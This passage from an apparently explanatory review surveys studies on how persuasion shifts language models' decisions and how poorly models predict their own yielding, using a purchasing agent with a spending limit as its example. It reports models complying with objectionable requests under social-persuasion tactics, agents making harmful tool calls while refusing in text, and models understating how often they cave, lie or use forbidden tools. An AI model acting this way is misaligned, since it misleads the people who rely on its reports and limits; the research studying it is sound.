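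Agreement in the middle of a conversation can still mislead. On false claims, models often reported more agreement during the exchange than in their final decision. The researchers think that stronger models had talked weaker persuaders round and then agreed with the persuader's new position. When the final question reminded them of the original claim, their agreement dropped. Testers who stopped earlier would have counted these conversations as successful persuasion. Some researchers also ask models how confident they are as the conversation goes on, as Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*

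### Decisions

A decision commits the model to an outcome, such as fulfilling a request or ruling for one party. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School study, tested whether ordinary social persuasion makes models more willing to help with making regulated drugs. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar control prompt that did not. They ran every combination of prompt, principle, model and drug 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total. An AI judge rated each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

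The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

| Principle | Control (%) | With persuasion (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (consistency with an earlier step) | 47 | 83 | 36 |
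| Unity (shared identity) | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof (what others do) | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority (deference to experts) | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity (limited time or supply) | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking (praise or similarity) | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Compliance in the control conversations ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, so the setting of the request mattered about as much as the strongest persuasion. In the conversations that used persuasion, compliance was much higher for social proof than for unity, but unity produced the larger rise over its control. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects also depended on how they worded each one. Some of the 36-point rise for commitment may come from an earlier exchange that, in the published example, appeared in the persuasive version but not in the control.

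The 35.3 per cent covers only drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so it doesn't estimate how often they comply with such requests in general. The researchers chose these drugs after a pilot because persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100 per cent, and a rate stuck at zero would reveal little. An earlier study by the same group, using the older GPT-4o mini and a milder request, had found a larger rise, from 33.4 to 72.1 per cent. Reasoning may therefore help models resist persuasion, but the newer models were still susceptible. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them.

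A model that hears only one side can give way without judging whether the argument is good. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested what happens when a model hears both sides. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations decided the cases. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so every advocate would win about half the time if the model judging the case ignored the arguments.

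Their measure for a pair of advocates is |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is 0.25. For the most unequal pairings, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 across judges, so the better advocate won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The outcome therefore depended partly on who was arguing, regardless of the merits of the case.

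GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score of the judges, but its verdicts were easy to change. Its score was low because it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so neither advocate gained much of an advantage. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58 per cent of trials. In another test, each model first decided a case without any arguments and then read an argument for the opposite result, and GPT-5-nano switched 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning also had a fairly low score with two advocates, but it changed its verdict in only 14 per cent of trials when the order changed and in 19 per cent when it read the opposing argument alone.

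Small changes to such a test can greatly affect the results. Adding the model's own first verdict to the conversation lowered the proportion of switches from 19 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.1, but raised it from 11 to 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget. The researchers attribute the rise to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user, but with two advocates there is no single user to go along with.

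### Words and tool actions

An agent that can use tools may refuse a request in writing and carry it out anyway. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) sent 30 models 108 harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants by sex, and gave the models 21 ordinary office tools. They ran 194,400 trials, varying the language, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and whether the request included a sentence of social pressure.

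The models made tool calls with some real content in 16,822 of these trials. In 8.57 per cent of those cases, the model made a harmful call while refusing or objecting in its text. For example, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. Someone reading only the text could have taken these cases for safe refusals. When the researchers later replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69 per cent of the contradictory cases changed the company's records or settings.

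The gap affected under 1 per cent of all trials, but its frequency varied widely between models. Half of Llama 4 Scout's substantive calls fell into this category, whereas GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive calls. The exact rate is uncertain. In a small Portuguese sample, a human reader confirmed only two thirds of the AI judge's labels of this type. On another sample, judges from three developers put the rate at 6.9 to 8.7 per cent, so they agreed at least that the problem exists. The purchasing agent could therefore say "I won't pay more than 500" and make the payment in the same session, without any further argument from the seller.

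Social pressure had modest effects in these trials. Under a system prompt that didn't mention ethics, models took harmful actions in 12.3 per cent of trials without added pressure and 15.1 per cent when the request claimed prior approval. Appeals to colleagues' behaviour lowered the rate to 10.7 per cent, although a similar principle had raised compliance by 19 points in the Wharton study. Instructions to weigh requests carefully and refuse harmful ones had a much larger effect, reducing the overall rate from 13.6 to 2.8 per cent.

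Longer persuasion can also affect a model's stated position and its behaviour differently. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds on moral dilemmas and on requests that raised safety concerns. They measured the second model's stated position and the position implied by the action or tool it chose. When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 per cent of cases but its behaviour in only 43.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 27.2 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 37.8 per cent. Stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour changed more as the conversation went on. A short test of opinions alone could therefore overstate the risk of a bad purchase for one agent and understate it for another.

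Persuasion might affect later work on a different subject, an effect Jeong and colleagues call persuasion propagation. They gave an agent either a persuasive argument on an unrelated topic or neutral text with the same structure, then asked it to write code or research a question on the web. Web research took 96 seconds on average after persuasion and 61 after the neutral text, and the agent visited slightly more websites. Coding took 25 seconds after persuasion and 51 after the neutral text.

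Their other figures make it doubtful that persuasion was the cause. Agents that received no extra text spent 83 seconds on web research and 21 on coding, closer to the persuaded agents' times than to the neutral group's. The neutral text may therefore have caused much of the difference. The persuasive text also had much the same effect on web research whether or not the agent had changed its mind. A firmer result is that how readily an agent changed its stated view did not reliably predict how much its later behaviour changed. The purchasing agent's owner can therefore infer little from its steadiness in discussion about what it will do with his money.

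### Why a yield rate of zero is not the goal

An agent that never pays more than 500 dollars will also turn down the printer with the 90-dollar spare drum. Suttle and Lillis describe a similar tension for judges, who are bad at their job if they never respond to a compelling argument or if they always side with the most convincing advocate. Some of the influence they measured came from the substance of the arguments. In all eight comparisons, an advocate that had seen the points made in the real case beat a copy of itself that hadn't, though usually by a small margin.

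To tell good judgement from weakness, testers need to include cases in which the model should change its mind. Tan, Chin and colleagues tested both misleading persuasion and valid corrections in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.3 per cent of a set of difficult exam questions correctly. A model that ignored everything it was told could score perfectly on the misleading half of the test, but it would fail the half with valid corrections.

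Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both the good and bad effects of challenging a model's answer. He asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without giving a reason, that he doubted their answer. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of right answers that a model then abandoned, and the correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

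Giving Qwen3-4B more room to reason before it answered again increased the share of right answers it abandoned, but increased the share of wrong answers it corrected far more. With at most 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

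If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, *a* was 0.66, so the gain in accuracy was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. Pushback helps when *a* is below the break-even point *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76 per cent in this case, because a model with more right first answers has more to lose by reconsidering. OLMo-2 7B got 76.6 per cent of an easier set of science questions right, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 per cent, and lost 1.2 points after the challenge, though this too could be chance.

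The same rule applies to a spending limit. Suppose an owner's spending limits are right 95 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, an agent that is open to argument needs a correction rate more than 19 times its cave rate to do better than one that never moves. The agent should therefore give way rarely, and mostly when the limit is wrong. A seller is also a more dangerous challenger than Lee was, because Lee questioned right and wrong answers alike, whereas a seller always pushes the price up and can choose whichever argument works. But a seller may have real evidence, and Lee gave none.

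It may be difficult to make a model firmer without also making it stubborn. Lee reduced Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1 per cent to zero by altering its activations, but its correction rate fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent and its accuracy stayed the same. The model had to answer without reasoning first in that experiment, and caving and correcting separated more clearly when it could write long replies. Lee also tried a system prompt that told the model not to change its answer without a reason, but with short replies this only lowered the cave rate from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent. Telling an agent to stand firm may have as little effect, although larger models may follow such an instruction better than one with 4 billion parameters.

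Here too, the wording of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its answer. When OLMo-2 7B could reply at length to the exam questions, it opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its right answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, it never changed an answer. How firm the model appears therefore depends on whether a tester counts concessions or changed answers, and on whether the model is allowed to reason in its reply.

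### What a declared limit would have to specify

"I am hard to persuade" is too vague to test, because no single figure covers every way of persuading a model. Scores for how well models persuade others have a similar problem. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published measures on the same 15 models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. Some models scored low on certain tasks because they refused to try, so the scores mixed ability with willingness. A low yield rate can likewise result from good judgement, indifference to every argument or, as with GPT-5-nano, confusion.

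A sensible limit would name its topic, since a model that resists false factual claims may still give way on matters of opinion. The value of a used printer is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of opinion. The limit would also name the kinds of argument it covers. The agent might be good at ignoring flattery but poor at noticing that it has already made a small concession, and a promise about "pressure" in general would hide that difference.

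The agent should state the number of turns, because it may hold its position for two messages but give it up by the tenth. It should also say whether the limit applies to one negotiation or to all of them, since a seller who can start again gets more chances. Most importantly, it should say in advance what would count as good evidence. Otherwise, it could afterwards call any payment over 500 dollars a justified change of mind, and the owner couldn't show that it had yielded.

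The agent could say: "If a seller offers no new evidence, I will pay more than 500 dollars for this printer in at most one in twenty negotiations of up to twenty messages each. If the seller documents an extra that you would otherwise have to buy, I may go higher, but only by what it would cost you." Models may be poor at predicting how often they will yield, so the one-in-twenty figure would have to come from trials. Testers could check the two sentences separately. One group of sellers would have no new evidence, and the agent should pay more than 500 dollars in at most one in twenty of those negotiations. The other group would have proof of the spare drum, and the agent could pay them up to 590 dollars.

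## What models predict about their own yielding and what they then do

An agent that could forecast its own behavior under persuasion could estimate how often it would yield, say one time in twenty, without waiting for trials. Researchers test models for this ability by asking them how often they would do something and comparing the answer with how often they do it. Models predict quite well whether they will refuse a harmful request, but very poorly in which cases and how often they will give way to someone who insists.

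### Nine tests and fifteen ways to predict them

Blandfort and Pawar measured nine kinds of behaviour. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another. Others measure how often it lies when its instructions pressure it to, uses a forbidden tool under escalating pressure, picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, or resorts to blackmail and similar misconduct in staged scenarios. In two tests, the model acts as an airline service agent dealing with a customer who keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One records whether the model gives in, and the other records whether it passes the customer to a human. The last two tests cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans, and knowledge of exam subjects.

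Each test has several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the researchers measured a rate for each. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in all.

They then compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. In the simplest, the model reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many cases out of 100 it would act in the stated way. Other methods also show the model its measured record in other conditions, or the exact questions from the test. In some, the model picks which of two situations would more likely lead it to act that way. Two methods run new trials on imitation scenarios instead of asking the model for a prediction.

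The rest are controls. The researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", gave the model's record to an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), and used other models' answers about themselves to predict the model under test. A model with privileged access should do better than these controls. The researchers wrote down thirteen expectations before scoring the final data. Nine held, one held in part and three failed.

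The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of a test.

| Basis of the prediction | All tests | Pushback test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Description only, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| Own record, read by the model itself | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| Same record, read by the outside analyst | +0.28 | +0.37 |
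| Exact questions, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Exact questions, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.43 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.67 |

Seeing the exact questions raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.24. But the models did just as well when the question was about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's answers had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The bottom row is higher because it uses measured behaviour, which the models did not have when answering questions about themselves.

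A model's record also helped with prediction, but the outside analyst made better predictions from it than the model did. In a separate comparison, the smaller models predicted no better from their own records than from one another's.

These failures would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing particular for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation belongs to the individual model:

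share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. On the knowledge test the share was only about 0.04, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects.

On the airline policy test the share was about 0.97, so each model had its own pattern of giving in, and other models' behaviour didn't help predict it. Self-knowledge would have been most useful here, but the correlation for self-reports was +0.01. The test is also the closest in the study to the purchasing agent's position, since the customer keeps pushing and only the agent's restraint stops it from breaking the policy. However, the correlation is based on seven conditions per model, and a conversation could run to forty steps, which makes the outcome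 hard for anyone to forecast.

### A user who insists

In the pushback test, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. After it answers, the user says a different option is right and asks it to reconsider. The model has to predict its cave rate (the share of right answers it abandons) by estimating how many times out of 100 such situations it would switch to the user's option.

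Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would cave 0 per cent of the time on every subject. In the example that Blandfort and Pawar give, it also answered 0 per cent when they asked about a capable AI assistant. Because its predictions never varied, their correlation with its actual cave rates was undefined, and the researchers scored it as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, the correlation was +0.20. The other models' average cave rates, which don't depend on Llama's predictions, correlated with Llama's actual rates at +0.37.

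The user in this test does not even offer an argument. Llama's measured rates varied by subject, so its answer of zero was false for at least some subjects. Across all the models, self-reports on this test averaged 8 percentage points too low.

Lee found that how often a model caves depends on how long its reply can be, so a forecast of the cave rate could be accurate for one reply limit and wrong for another. The test also leaves out cases where a model corrects a wrong answer, so it can't show whether a model knows when it would be right to give way.

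### Knowing where and knowing how much

A correlation between a model's predicted and actual rates of yielding across conditions shows whether the two rise and fall together, but not how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the purchasing agent overpays in 10 per cent of negotiations with sellers who flatter it, 20 per cent with sellers who invent a rival buyer, and 30 per cent with sellers who start by asking for a small concession. If it forecasts 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the correlation is 1, although the forecasts are 18 percentage points too low on average. If it forecasts 20 per cent for all three, the forecasts don't show which tactics work better on it, but they are right on average and none is off by more than 10 points.

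The correlation of +0.04 measures how well the predictions rank sellers, which matters to an owner deciding which sellers to avoid. It doesn't show that declared limits are false. For an owner who wants to know whether the agent will stay within a stated yield rate, the signed error, which is the predicted rate minus the measured one, is more relevant.

Self-reports were 19 points too low on average across the nine tests. They were 12 points too low for giving in to the airline customer, 34 for lying under pressure and 42 for using the forbidden tool. On the forbidden-tool test, every model gave practically the same answer in every condition, that it would never use the tool.

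For some models, that answer was true. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in any of the test conditions, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on. Blandfort and Pawar left such cases out of the averages because a rate that is always zero gives nothing to rank. The 42-point figure therefore covers only the models that misbehaved, and would be smaller if the average included the others. The researchers also can't rule out that some frontier models behaved well because they recognised a test. GPT-5.5 made the same denial as the models that went on to use the tool, so an owner could not have told from the denial whether a model would use it.

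Questionnaires that ask models to rate statements about themselves show a similar gap. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to each model 30 times. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was 0.09, which could be due to chance. The partial exception was wordiness, at 0.40.

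Contreras also found that, on one trait, the models' self-ratings agreed much more with AI judges (0.53) than with human judges (0.18). An AI judge may share a model's mistaken picture of how AI systems behave, so its agreement with a self-report is weak evidence that the report is accurate. The pushback test largely avoids this problem because researchers can see whether a model has changed its choice.

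### The effect of asking about "you"

Blandfort and Pawar found that asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted rates 15 points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for "you", so they were not just lowering every number. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final data, so it is less secure than their planned results.

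A more flattering answer isn't always a less accurate one:

| Test | Error when asked about "you" (points) | Error when asked about AI agents in general (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Giving in to the airline customer | −12 | −5 |
| Misconduct in staged scenarios | −33 | −17 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
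| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |

For wrong answers that earn points, models' predictions about themselves were nearly right on average, but their predictions about AI agents in general were far too pessimistic. For the forbidden tool, both predictions were far too optimistic, so most of the error came from excessive optimism about AI systems rather than from being asked about "you". Ignoring direction, the average error was 25 points when the question was about "you" and 27 when it was about AI agents in general. An owner who asks about AI agents in general can therefore remove much of the models' bias in their own favor, but won't get a more accurate estimate.

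Part of the reason may be that models take the question about "you" as a request for a policy rather than a forecast. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of answers about AI agents in general. Models tended to state what they would not do when asked about themselves, and to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general.

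The follow-up gives little support to reading this as a sign that models know their yield rates and would report them if asked in the right way. Changing who the question was about altered how high the answers were and how often they were zero, but answers about "you" contained no detectable extra information about how the model differed from others.

Predictions were less accurate when the question described the behaviour more explicitly. One Gemini model predicted that it would pick the higher-scoring option 75 per cent of the time on average, but zero per cent when the question said that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Similarly, an owner who asks "Would you let a seller manipulate you into overpaying?" may get a firmer denial than one who asks "How often would you end up above 500 dollars?"

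*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which also covered 25 models, found a similar bias. All of them rated themselves in the lower half of the scale on an impulsiveness questionnaire, but most scored above 50 per cent for impulsive behaviour in scenarios built from its statements.

### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models describe their own behavior more accurately than smaller models do. On four tests that need no long interaction, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, with an uncertainty range from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher. The study could therefore have missed a modest gain. It also used only low reasoning effort.

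Across the twelve entries, those that scored higher on the knowledge questions also tended to give more accurate self-reports (correlation +0.48), though with so few entries this could be chance. There was no such relation when models could see the exact questions. Where the frontier models predicted better, they mostly improved just as much on the question about AI agents in general, which suggests that they were reading the questions more skilfully.

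### Signs of self-knowledge on the pushback test

The study's clearest evidence of self-knowledge comes from the pushback test. Blandfort and Pawar calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well a model's predictions track its own behaviour after accounting for how other models behave. If most models give in often on law and rarely on mathematics, a model doesn't score higher by predicting the same pattern for itself, but it does by correctly predicting that it is unusually firm on law.

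When models saw the exact questions, the partial correlation was +0.21 on the pushback test (uncertainty range +0.06 to +0.35) and +0.12 across all nine tests. The pushback result was not preregistered, and singling out one test of nine after the fact makes a lucky result more likely. A model could also get a positive partial correlation without knowing anything about itself, by noticing something in the questions that affects AI systems generally but happens not to show in the average of this small group. That explanation is quite plausible because the question about AI agents in general scored higher on the same test (+0.43 against +0.37).

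Some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they caved most. If a model does this consistently, someone who has measured its behaviour can reverse its answers to get better predictions. The researchers tried this by using one part of the data to learn whether to reverse the answers, then applying the result to the rest. On the pushback test, this raised the correlation from +0.23 to +0.35 for one method, in which the model sees two sets of questions and picks the one on which it is more likely to cave. For most other methods and tests, it made the predictions slightly worse.

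*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a parallel finding about bias. Models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on a test of implicit associations. A confident declaration of firmness might therefore be a warning sign in some models. An owner would have to run trials to identify those models, but the trials would also measure the yield rate, so the owner would no longer need the declaration.

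### Predicting refusals

Models have done much better at predicting their refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands, and worded each one three ways. He showed a model a request and asked whether it would refuse, then sent the same request in a new session and recorded what it did.

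| Model | Accuracy on all requests (%) | Requests refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Accuracy can be a misleading measure. Suppose a model refuses 200 requests out of 900 and complies with 700. If it predicts compliance every time, it is right in 78 per cent of cases without distinguishing the requests it will refuse from those it won't. A purchasing agent that overpays in 15 per cent of negotiations and always predicts that it won't is right 85 per cent of the time but predicts none of the overpayments.

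Gondil therefore also used signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of requests it complied with after predicting a refusal. Suppose the model predicts refusal for 197 of the 200 requests it refuses and for 64 of the 700 it complies with. Its hit rate is then 98.5 per cent and its false-alarm rate 9.1 per cent. The measure of sensitivity, called d-prime, is

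*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is zero for 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below it. In this example, *z*(0.985) is 2.17 and *z*(0.091) is −1.33, so *d′* is 3.50. A model that predicted refusal equally often whether or not it went on to refuse would score zero. The score from these invented counts is close to the 3.51 that Gondil reports for Claude Sonnet 4. The other models scored between 2.40 and 3.29.

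A second measure, the criterion, shows which way a model leans:

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, *c* is −0.42, and a negative value means that the model predicts refusal too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned this way, with 60 false alarms and only 3 unforeseen refusals, so it nearly always erred by claiming to be firmer than it was. GPT-5.2 erred in both directions, with 45 false alarms and 55 unforeseen refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly towards predicting compliance.

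All four models' predictions were much less accurate for requests that they refused only sometimes. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Each request had three wordings, and a model typically refused one or two wordings of a borderline request, so anyone who made the same prediction for all three would be right at most two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about that. The two Claude models scored 75 to 79 per cent, so they seem to have had some idea of which wordings they would refuse.

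A model's stated confidence, for example that it would refuse, was a useful guide to its behaviour for only some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence, it was right 98.3 per cent of the time. Llama was right 76.3 per cent of the time at the same level, which was below its overall accuracy, and GPT-5.2 stated full confidence in 80 per cent of the predictions it got wrong.

The high figures in Gondil's study are hard to interpret. The study is a single-author preprint, and an automated classifier labelled the replies. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering an alternative. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9 to 56.8 per cent.

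The study also lacks Blandfort and Pawar's controls, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy came from self-knowledge and how much from familiarity with what AI systems usually refuse.

Nobody argued with the models in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), but one of its examples is still relevant to persuasion. A persuader tries to change what a model does by changing what it reads, so a model can predict its own yielding only if it can predict which changes would work. In the example, a model that had complied with a request had to say which of three additions to the prompt was most likely to make it refuse. It chose the one that sounded most forceful, an instruction to assume the worst and refuse if any misuse was possible. That instruction produced no refusals in five attempts, while a demand for a rigid output format produced one, though a single refusal could be chance.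 A purchasing agent may likewise guard against a seller's threats and then be swayed by something it hadn't recognized as pressure.

### Explanations of decisions already made

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of a decision helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave, and each model gave a verdict and explained it. Five other models then predicted each original model's verdict on a case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without.

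If *A*₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the measure is

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average gain was only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 per cent on diagnosing diabetes.

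The researchers also swapped each explanation for one from a different model that had reached the same verdict. The models' own explanations worked better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The advantage could partly come from models reading their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the one family that doesn't write out its reasoning. However, the substitute explanations always came from a different family, so Song and colleagues' objection to earlier comparisons applies here too. A near-copy of the model might have explained its verdicts just as well.

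Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. The smallest models had the highest rates, and most frontier models had rates between 6 and 9 per cent. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

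GPT-5.2's principle resembles a declared limit, because it describes what the model will do in cases it hasn't seen. The principle failed the first time a detail it treats as irrelevant changed. The cases in this study came from existing datasets, and nobody chose them to make the explanations fail. A seller who hears the purchasing agent explain why it turned down 560 dollars can look for a detail that makes that explanation fail, so the failure rate in a negotiation could be well above 15 per cent.

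### Why refusals are easier to predict than yielding

One difference between these studies is that Gondil's models predicted a single reply, while a yield rate covers many. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence that predicting single replies and predicting rates are separate abilities, since training models on the first hardly improved the second. But this difference can't explain the whole gap between the studies' results. When Blandfort and Pawar's models saw the exact questions, they also predicted one outcome at a time, and the researchers averaged the answers. The correlation on the pushback test was still only +0.37.

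The range of cases probably matters more. Only 32 to 38 of Gondil's 300 requests were borderline for the Claude models, which nearly always refused or nearly always answered the rest. Accuracy on refusals fell towards chance as the cases became less clear. In the pushback test, the models had to predict whether they cave more often in law or in chemistry, which they couldn't tell from the subjects' names. Mayne and colleagues' observers also had an easier task than predicting from scratch, because they already knew the model's verdict on a nearly identical case.

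Pressure is the remaining difference, and its effect is harder to isolate. Neither Gondil nor Mayne and colleagues had anyone try to change a model's mind. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models underestimated their own yielding by 8 points when a user objected once to an exam answer, and by 42 points when they faced escalating pressure, through six tactics, to use a forbidden tool. But using a forbidden tool is more shameful than changing an exam answer, so the larger error may reflect the models' reluctance to admit they would do it. The error was 12 points with the airline customer, who kept pushing for something less serious.

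If asked whether it would pay 5,000 dollars for a used printer, the purchasing agent would probably say no and be right. But 560 dollars is much closer to what the printer might be worth, and the seller has twenty messages to argue for that price. In that case, the owner would learn more from the record of other agents in similar negotiations than from his agent's own forecast. If his agent has its own pattern of giving in, as the models at the airline desk did, he would have to test the agent itself.

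## Whether a declared limit holds in the same conversation and in a new one

A language model takes in the whole conversation each time it generates a reply. If the purchasing agent has written "No argument will make me pay more than 500 dollars", that sentence is still in its input when the seller's twentieth message arrives. In the text that models learn from, people who have just announced a firm position usually go on defending it. A model that does the same would be more likely to refuse because it had said that it would. The declaration could then help to make itself true, even if the agent knew nothing about its own firmness when it wrote the sentence.

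Let *p*₁ be the share of negotiations in which the agent gives way when it can see its declaration, and *p*₀ the share when it can't. Suppose *p*₁ is 5 per cent, *p*₀ is 15 per cent, and the agent has claimed that it gives way in at most 10 per cent of negotiations. The claim is true in the conversation where the agent made it and false in a new one. The same is true of any claimed maximum *b* with *p*₁ ≤ *b* < *p*₀.

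Consistency can also help the seller. If the agent writes in its fifth message that the printer does look better than in the photographs, that sentence stays in the conversation too, and the agent may try to be consistent with it. In the Wharton study, consistency with an earlier step raised compliance more than any other principle. But not all models stick to what they have said. When Suttle and Lillis added a model's first verdict to the conversation, GPT-5.1 switched sides less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched five times as often.

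### Stated intentions in one conversation and across two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared what models said they intended with what they did, first within one conversation and then across separate ones. It used a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that a person's intention to do something predicts whether they do it. According to the theory, that intention depends on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they think they have.

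Each item on such a questionnaire specifies an action, its target, the context and the time. A personality test might ask people whether they are cautious in general, whereas such an item asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In studies of people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. For broad personality traits, the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20.

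The researchers gave the questionnaire and four tasks to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The sycophancy task is the closest to persuasion. A model answers a moral dilemma, reads an opinion that conflicts with its answer, and answers again. The researchers record how often it changes its answer. In the honesty task, a model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. The other two tasks are a card game with penalties, which measures risk-taking, and a test of stereotyped associations.

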